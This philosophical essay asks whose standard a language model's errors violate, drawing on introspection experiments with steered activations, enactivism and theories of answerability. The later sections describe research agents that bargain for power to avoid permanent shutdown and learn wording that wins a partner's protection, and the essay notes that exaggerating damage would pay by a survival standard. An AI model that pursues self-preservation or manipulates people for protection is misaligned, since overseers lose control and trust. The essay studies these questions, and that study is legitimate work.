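A more basic limit is that such a model cannot distinguish text it generated from identical text inserted by someone else. Suppose a model makes "Canberra" the more likely answer, but random sampling picks "Sydney". If a researcher had inserted "Sydney" at the same point, the text would be identical, and so would the activations that the model computes from it. The model can respond only to indirect evidence of authorship, such as the label that marks its turn or how closely the text resembles what it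 would have written. A system that kept a separate log of its outputs could tell the two cases apart.

### A word the model didn't choose

A model can still compare a word with what its earlier activations made likely. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this in Claude models, in experiments that Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) had announced the previous October. The procedure was:

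1. Lindsey shows Claude a sentence and asks what word comes to mind.
2. He prefills the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. He asks whether Claude meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude usually answers that it was an accident.
4. He repeats the test, but adds a pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations for the sentence, which comes before the reply. Claude now more often answers that it meant to say "bread", and invents a reason.

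Lindsey found the pattern for "bread" by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He used 50 pairs of sentences and words. In Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern worked best just over halfway through the network.

Several controls support this result. Claude disowned the inserted word less often when Lindsey added the pattern for that word than when he added a pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the inserted word's pattern to the later question instead of the sentence didn't have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that Claude could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the pattern had not overwritten it.

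Claude seems to disown "bread" because the word doesn't fit an earlier state of the network, even though it isn't a false answer to the question of what comes to mind. Both versions of the test use the same text, so reading the text can't explain why Claude's verdict changes. The experiment therefore comes closer than Tsui's or McKenzie's to showing a system that checks its output against an internal standard.

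The standard has nothing to do with truth, as the question about Australia's capital shows:

| Most probable answer beforehand | Answer that appears | True? | Departure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | no |
| Canberra | Sydney | no | yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | no | no |
| Sydney | Canberra | yes | yes |

A model that corrected only departures would fix the mistake in the second row but miss the one in the third. In the fourth, it would replace a true answer with a false one. Departures can happen in ordinary use when sampling picks an unlikely word.

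It is less certain that Claude consults an *intention*. It may store a prediction of its next word and look it up later. It could also work out what it would have said when Lindsey asks his question, because the altered activations for the sentence are still available then. Lindsey accepts a range of possibilities between these two. In either case, Claude doesn't remember choosing the word, because it accepts "bread" without having chosen it.

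G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, but prefilled the answer with "Haggis is". When asked, the model reported that someone had prefilled its answer. G. and Lindsey then replaced the model's stored activations for the question with those from a request to describe haggis. Across the five topics they tested this way, the replacement lowered the model's probability of reporting a prefill from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 in one topic and below 0.01 in the others. It had this effect even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to say whether its answer was prefilled.

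This experiment gives weaker evidence about intentions than Lindsey's. Activations from a request to describe haggis contain a different question as well as a different plan. "Haggis is" would be a natural way to start answering that question, so the model may only have checked whether its answer fitted what the user seemed to have asked.

### How well the introspection results hold up

Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In one experiment, he told Claude that he might insert a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. Sometimes the concept affected its wording even though it denied detecting anything. In one such trial, the inserted thought was about the ocean, and Claude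 denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

Other researchers have since repeated this experiment on open models, with mixed results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models detected that something unusual had happened but often misidentified the concept, guessing common and concrete ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found that models detect insertions at modest rates. According to Macar, a co-first author, the models gave no false alarms, and the ability is absent after pretraining and emerges in later training.

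A more damaging criticism is that insertions may just make a model more likely to answer "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that in its tests, insertions had this effect on all yes-or-no questions, which entirely explained the apparent detection. Lindsey had checked for this by asking Claude unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers, so the criticism may apply to some models and methods but not others.

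The wording of the question also matters a great deal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights during the first part of a conversation, then stopped and asked the model about the change. The model's probability of answering "yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how such detection might work, while false alarms rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. But with a vaguer question, meaningless filler text led to the highest accuracy, 84%. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. These results are hard to reconcile with a general ability to inspect activations.

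*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) grants that detection can be accurate but asks whether the model represents its own state or is just sensitive to irregularity. This distinction matters less for error than for introspection. The passenger who corrects "left" to "right" needs to respond to a mismatch between what she said and what she meant, but she doesn't need a theory of her own mind. Similarly, a model's verdict needs to depend on that particular mismatch. Lindsey's comparison with unrelated words suggests that it does, at least in some Claude models.

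Most of these criticisms concern the detection of inserted thoughts rather than the test in which Claude disowns a word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the two abilities were most sensitive to changes in different layers, so a failure to replicate one doesn't show that the other is illusory. For the same reason, successful replications of the better-known detection experiment lend little support to the idea that models check their words against earlier states.

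Researchers could combine Lindsey's method with Tsui's to find out which standard a model applies to a factual mistake. They could ask a model for the capital of Australia, prefill "Sydney" where it would have answered "Canberra", and check that it corrects the mistake. They could then repeat the test after adding a pattern for "Sydney" to the activations for the question, with a pattern for "Melbourne" as a control. If the model accepted "Sydney" much more often than in the control, its corrections would depend at least partly on what it had been about to say. If it still changed the answer to "Canberra", it would more probably be relying on what it knows about Australia.

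## Asking whose standard the error violates

A model that changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" is applying some standard, but that standard may not be the model's own. A thermostat's target of 20 degrees, for example, comes from the occupant.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a standard a system's own. Some say the system must depend on meeting the standard to continue existing. Others say the system must have committed itself to the standard, so that people can hold it to what it says. A third possibility is that a system can adopt a standard from someone else, as a child does from a teacher.

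### A flame that keeps itself burning

Bickhard starts from two ways a thing can last. An atom lasts because breaking it up takes a lot of energy, and it would last just as well if it were sealed off. A candle flame, which would soon go out in a sealed jar, lasts only because it keeps producing the conditions it needs. Its heat melts the wax, vaporises it in the wick and keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, while the rising air carries off waste and draws in fresh oxygen.

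On Bickhard's account, whatever helps such a process continue *serves a function* for it. Melting wax serves a function for the flame whether or not anyone wants the candle lit. But the flame has no other way to keep itself going when the wax runs out. The bacterium can keep swimming or tumble, and it tumbles when it is swimming towards less sugar, selecting the option that helps it survive in its present conditions.

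Teleosemantics starts from what it is to *have* a function. Past selection gives a heart the function of pumping, and the heart serves that function when it pumps. Bickhard reverses the order:

1. Supplying the muscles with oxygen serves a function for the animal.
2. Oxygen can't reach the muscles unless the blood circulates.
3. The blood can't circulate unless something in the heart's position pumps it.
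4. The rest of the animal therefore depends on the heart to pump, and this gives the heart its function.

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because the rest of the animal still depends on it. The heart of a lion that sprang into existence a moment ago, Bickhard's version of Swampman, would have this function too. He objects that if only a lion with ancestors had functions, those functions would make no difference to what the lion does, since the two lions behave identically. That isn't decisive, because a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. His better argument is that selection can favour a new organ only if it is already useful to the animal. This usefulness seems to be a standard that applies before there is any history of selection.

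Bickhard's standard depends on the system, not on anyone's interpretation of it. Too little sugar is bad for a bacterium even if nobody is studying it. A thermostat lasts as well in a drawer as on a wall, so no room temperature is bad for it in this sense unless it damages the thermostat. A language model's weights are a file that stays the same on a disk whether the model's answers were right or wrong.

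A *running* model does need a constant supply of electricity, and good answers might help keep it coming because customers pay for them. By Bickhard's bare definition, a true answer could then serve a function for the running model, though a flattering answer might serve it better. But the company, rather than the model, buys the electricity and changes its plans when customers leave, so it would be more natural to say that the company maintains itself by using the model.

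### An identity that the system could lose

Enactivists, who think that minds arise from the ways living things sustain themselves, describe more fully what such a system needs. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) builds on two requirements. One is *autonomy*, which in this technical sense means that the system consists of processes that each enable at least one other and depend on at least one other, and that would break down without this support. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough to react. Enactivists call such a system precarious because it has to keep working to avoid falling apart.

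The other requirement is *adaptivity*, which means the system regulates its interactions with its surroundings to avoid conditions that would make it break down. Kiverstein and colleagues hold that a system with both properties has a point of view from which its actions can succeed or fail.

They don't think all norms come from survival, because habits can sustain themselves too. One of their examples is smoking. Each cigarette makes the next more likely, and a smoker may feel that an evening without one has gone wrong, even though smoking shortens her life. Robots that physically produce themselves have proved difficult to build, so some researchers have tried instead to build robots with self-sustaining habits.

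Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply three criteria for agency to ChatGPT:

| Criterion | A bacterium | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: it produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings | Its metabolism builds its parts and its membrane | People build and maintain it |
| Normativity: its own needs make things good or bad for it | Sugar feeds it and poisons damage it | People chose the loss that shaped it, and its answers don't put it at risk |
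| Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its actions | It moves itself towards sugar | It responds to prompts, though its own output partly steers it |

They conclude that ChatGPT fails the first two criteria and partly fails the third. They explain the third with the example of a hospital patient whose nurse may do exactly what he needs, though her actions are not his. They also find it hard to say what the first criterion should apply to in ChatGPT, since "the system" could mean the text it is processing, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware.

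Barandiaran and Almendros say that ChatGPT has no norms of its own, and offer as evidence that a model can identify its errors when someone asks but never realises them otherwise. This no longer holds for reasoning models, which often write "Wait" and go back without being asked. But their argument doesn't rest on this evidence, because by their criteria a model that caught all its mistakes would still lack norms of its own if its existence didn't depend on catching them.

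### Surviving and being right

A candle flame that melts too little wax goes out, but it was not mistaken about the wax. Self-maintenance gives the flame a standard of success without giving it anything that could be true or false. Bickhard would agree, since he thinks representation begins only when a system indicates what its interactions will lead to.

Where a system does have beliefs, the two standards can conflict. Imagine villagers who believe a demon lives in a cave and kills anyone who enters. There is no demon, but the cave is full of poisonous gas, so the belief keeps them alive. A traveller correctly believes there is gold in the cave, goes in to get it and dies. If survival set the standard for beliefs, the villagers would be right and the traveller would be wrong.

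Bickhard could reply that the villagers really represent entering the cave as ending badly, which is correct. But they may also be wrong in a way that does them no harm. For example, they might leave a little food outside every evening and believe that the demon eats it, when in fact foxes do.

It is also unclear why staying in existence should matter so much to correctness. Bickhard says only that some things are functional relative to a flame's continuing to burn, not that the flame ought to continue. We can assess things relative to any outcome, including a room at 20 degrees. Continued existence is special because it is the system's own, which is a good reason to say that starvation is bad for a bacterium, but a weak reason to say that survival decides whether someone is right about the capital of Australia.

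Enactivists can give a better answer by appealing to habits. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a philosopher's habits and interests form an identity that gives her goals, such as making a good contribution to a debate. Getting things right could be part of such an identity without helping her survive. But if truth can become her standard in this way, we need a reason to think that only something with a metabolism could acquire it. Enactivists can point out that her habits also have to sustain themselves, while a model's weights persist without upkeep. That is a real difference in how the standard persists, but it doesn't change what the standard requires.

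### An agent that can die

Engineers can give an artificial system something to lose. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) defines a kind of artificial agency with three requirements. The system needs a continuing body, real or simulated, that limits what it can do and bears the consequences. It needs to take part in exchanges that change both it and its partner. And its ability to continue must be at risk, with its actions affecting that risk and the risk shaping what it does later.

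A chat model that keeps no record between conversations meets none of these requirements in full. An assistant with a lasting memory meets only the second, and a robot that carries out tasks meets only the first. Chen and Chen list six existing systems that meet all three. In one, four agents based on language models each have a supply of power that shrinks every turn. They can negotiate for more, but an agent whose power reaches zero shuts down permanently.

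Chen and Chen also built an agent that learns how different ways of speaking affect a partner's willingness to protect it. The agent chooses what to say based on how the partner's response would affect its health and remaining life. When damage to its body persisted, its choice of words affected how long it could continue. When the researchers reset its body, its words still influenced the partner but no longer had that effect.

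The design shows that precariousness doesn't require biology, at least if a simulated body counts. A programmer decided that the agent "dies" at zero health, but a critic would need more than that to reject the example, because a bacterium didn't choose the chemistry that kills it either.

If such an agent gets more protection by exaggerating damage than by reporting it accurately, then exaggerating is the better choice by the standard of staying alive. If a language model in one of these simulations says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it makes the same mistake it would make if it had no power supply to maintain.

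### Competence without a living body

The success of language models is a problem for enactivists, many of whom thought that using language this well required *sense-making*, their term for having a living being's perspective on the world. Froese, in *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, poses a dilemma: either language models are sense-makers even though they have no living bodies, or using language this well doesn't require sense-making.

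Froese accepts the first option and proposes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker whose embodiment is technological. This departs from his earlier position in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, which he co-wrote with Durt and Fuchs. He argues that the case against AI drew much of its force from past failures with common sense, which language models have in practice overcome. He also thinks the second option would threaten the enactivist claim that people's thinking is bound up with their lived experience.

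That threat seems smaller than he suggests. Aeroplanes fly without flapping, but this doesn't show that flapping is irrelevant to how birds fly. People could use language through sense-making while models get the same results in another way, especially since the models learned from text that sense-makers wrote. Barandiaran and Almendros take this view when they describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks".

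Other enactivists have not adopted Froese's view. In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) argue that models have no norms of their own. They say that training on purposeful human text gives a model's output the structure of purposeful speech without giving the model any purposes.

Neither option in the dilemma would settle whose standard a model's errors violate. A system can meet a standard perfectly without that standard being its own, as a spelling checker can with its publisher's word list. Even if Froese is right that models have a perspective, we would still need to know whether being right about Canberra matters from that perspective.

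### Being held to what one says

When Ben wrongly tells a visitor that Sydney is the capital of Australia, he gives her permission to rely on what he says. If she asks how he knows, he should have an answer, and if she shows him that he is wrong, he should take it back. He also commits himself to what follows from his claim, such as that the capital is in New South Wales. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes conversation as a practice in which people keep score of each other's commitments and of whether they are entitled to them. On this view, a standard is Ben's own because he has made a commitment under it and others can hold him to that commitment.

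Several recent papers argue that this is what language models lack. Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, says that the meaning of a model's output still depends on people but is "dynamic" because the model, unlike a printed page, can produce new sentences to suit a context. He compares the states behind this output with people's implicit beliefs, which are also spread over many connections, learned statistically and hard to inspect. But he argues that a person, unlike a model, can be answerable for what she believes.

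Tortoreto thinks training on human ratings only calibrates a model to norms that exist outside it. But he denies that the missing element is consciousness or anything biological, and thinks a system with a different architecture could in principle have it.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. If a user points out that the capital is Canberra, the model apologises and uses the right name from then on, so it responds to a norm about correcting errors. But if the user starts a new conversation and asks again, the model may answer "Sydney" again. Leighton takes this to show that the model never really revised anything. To own its claims, a model would have to do three things:

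- recognise its earlier reasoning as its own
- treat that reasoning as a commitment that limits what it can say later
- resolve any conflicts, by defending, revising or withdrawing what it said

Leighton argues that neither written reasoning nor memory is enough. A model may reason to one answer to a moral dilemma, then to the opposite answer when someone rewords the question, without any pressure to reconcile the two. If a memory tool retrieves the first answer, the model may repeat or contradict it, depending on the context.

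If an AI system repeats a corrected mistake in a new conversation, the correction didn't last, but the system may still have taken responsibility for the mistake when it was corrected. Someone with severe amnesia may also repeat a mistake that a friend corrected yesterday, and she could have taken responsibility for it while she remembered it.

Leighton's three conditions suggest a better test, using an agent with lasting records. The agent could write five reports that rely on a population figure and later learn, while doing something else, that the figure was wrong. An agent that only responds to norms might use the right figure from then on. One that went back to the five reports and corrected only the conclusions that depended on the figure would be treating its earlier claims as commitments. The test would be convincing only if the agent did this without being told to review old work.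 Leighton would probably still object, because he thinks that owning a norm requires self-consciousness, but the behaviour would fit much of what his conditions describe.

No such test could satisfy Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*. He argues that exchanges between people and language models have three features, however capable the models become:

- Only the person enforces standards of correctness.
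- Only people are accountable for what follows.
- An output has a place in the conversation only if a person takes it up.

A model's output can be wrong without the model having made a mistake, because the model never undertook the commitment that failed. Fenoglio says that taking on a commitment means occupying a position among people who can challenge and sanction each other, rather than having an ability that a researcher could find in a system's behaviour or activations. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

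This helps explain why a chatbot's apology can seem hollow, since the apology puts nothing right and the chatbot loses nothing by making it. But if answerability is a social position, a system could gain it without changing. A parliament might make AI agents liable for false statements and require each to hold money for damages. An agent could then face sanctions for saying "Sydney" on Tuesday but not on Monday, although its weights and answer were the same on both days. It would be odd if the answer had started to violate the agent's own standard overnight.

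The view also seems too demanding for mistakes that are not claims. A dog that digs for a bone in the wrong place has made no commitment, and nobody can sensibly ask it for reasons, yet it appears to be wrong about where the bone is. A defender of answerability could say that the dog has merely failed to find a bone, but would have to say something similar about a baby who looks for a toy under the wrong cup. Answerability more plausibly explains what it takes to be responsible for an assertion than what it takes to be mistaken.

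### Whether other people's judgements are enough

Some philosophers require much less. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) consider what it takes to apply a concept incorrectly. There must be a difference between what is correct and what merely seems correct to whoever is using the concept. On one view, which they attribute to the philosopher Hlobil, it is enough that other people can assess the use. They think language models plausibly meet this condition, both during and after training. They also describe the rival view that a state's function supplies the standard.

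Their main example is a pattern in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When Anthropic researchers held this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. Anyone can judge that this answer misapplies the concept of the bridge.

But an encyclopedia with a wrong date also meets this condition, so meeting it doesn't show that the standard belongs to the system. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes taking part in a practice that has norms from being used by people within one. It disagrees with the philosopher Gubelmann, who thinks training on human feedback brings models into some of these practices.

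### Standards that came from someone else

A girl learns to add because her teacher gives her a star for each right answer. At first she may only want the stars. A few years later, she adds up a bill in a café, finds that it is wrong and complains. She might even find a mistake in her teacher's marking. By then the standard for correct addition is plainly her own, although she would not have it without her teacher or a brain that evolution made capable of learning it.

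So a standard can become a system's own even if it came from outside. This weakens the argument that a model's norms can't be its own because people chose its loss function. Cuffari and colleagues themselves stress that people become who they are by taking in other people's ways of speaking. They say their paper draws on years of conversations in which they learned the questions and norms of their field.

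The girl's case also shows the need for a further condition, *integration*. She uses the standard well beyond the classroom, and it connects with her other beliefs and plans. We could look for the same thing in a language model. If a model marks a pupil's answer of "Sydney" as wrong, it should also detect the mistake in the travel plan it wrote earlier, which sends a visitor to Sydney to see the national parliament. A spelling checker lacks integration because its word list affects only which words it underlines.

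Her standard also has some *stability*. She doesn't accept the bill just because the waiter sounds confident. Cuffari and colleagues mention some commercial models' tendency to please their users, which developers have been trying to reduce. If a model gives up "Canberra" as soon as a user insists on "Sydney", its answer depends more on the user's approval than on the facts. A model with a stable standard of accuracy should still respond to evidence. It might change its answer in 5 of 100 conversations when the user only insists, but in 90 of 100 when the user supplies good evidence that the capital has moved.

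These two conditions aren't sufficient, because a network of thermostats could share a set point, apply it throughout a building and keep it for years. The girl can also revise her standards. Perhaps school taught her both to trust the textbook and to check her own sums. When she finds that an answer in the back of the book is wrong, she stops treating the book as the final authority. She uses one standard to correct the other without being told which to keep.

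*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* argues that models can't be wrong by their own standards, because a model doesn't understand a reward as a reason and can't consider whether to accept it. This is true of ordinary training, which has no step where the model could object to a change in its weights.

Some kinds of training give the model a larger role. In Constitutional AI, as Barandiaran and Almendros describe it, people write a list of principles. The model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and training then makes it more likely to give answers like the rewritten ones. In a later stage, a second model trained on the same principles supplies the rewards. The model's own criticisms therefore help to shape its later weights, but the procedure doesn't let it amend the principles that people wrote.

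A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so any lasting revision would have to be stored elsewhere, such as in notes. An agent might discover that two of its standards conflict, for example because the answers its users rate highly are often false. If it wrote a note to put accuracy first, and kept following it even when its ratings fell, it would have some of the girl's power to revise. The revision would count for less if its developers had already told it to put accuracy first.

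People's power to revise their standards is limited too. Nobody can examine all their standards at once, because they need some of them to judge the others. Young children can hardly revise their standards at all, yet a toddler who fits a block into the wrong hole and frowns seems to be applying a standard of her own. So it would be a mistake to require full power to revise a standard before calling it one's own. But if a system cannot revise its standard at all, and someone else can replace that standard as easily as a publisher replaces a word list, there is little reason to call it the system's own.

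Enactivists could object that the girl and a language model start out differently. She already had needs and habits before she met the teacher, and Cuffari and colleagues think that people develop through the friction between such needs and what others expect of them. A network before training has random weights and no such needs or habits. This is probably the deepest difference between the two cases, but it best explains why being right comes to matter to the girl.

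### Having a standard without having a stake

A standard can apply to someone who doesn't care about meeting it. A bored man filling in a crossword may not mind whether he gets 7 down right. He still tries "otter", sees that the last letter doesn't fit and rubs it out. His first answer was wrong by a standard he was using himself.

Things can also matter to an organism that has hardly any beliefs to get right or wrong. Sugar matters to a bacterium, for example, in the sense that the bacterium will die without it. So Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that ChatGPT has no concern for achieving its goals may be a good reason to deny that anything matters to it. But it doesn't follow that the model has no standard of correctness, unless a standard always requires concern, and the man with the crossword suggests that it doesn't.

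An enactivist could reply that the man cares about other things, and that something that had never cared about anything couldn't have standards at all. That may be true of people, who probably learn most of their standards by wanting things. But the enactivist would need a further argument to show that a system couldn't acquire a standard another way, for instance through training that rewarded accuracy and later use that extended the standard to new cases.

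Chen and Chen's simple experiment separates the two. When they reset the agent's body, its choice of words no longer affected its survival but still influenced its partner. Such an agent could wrongly expect a plea for help to win protection, even though the mistake would no longer shorten its life.
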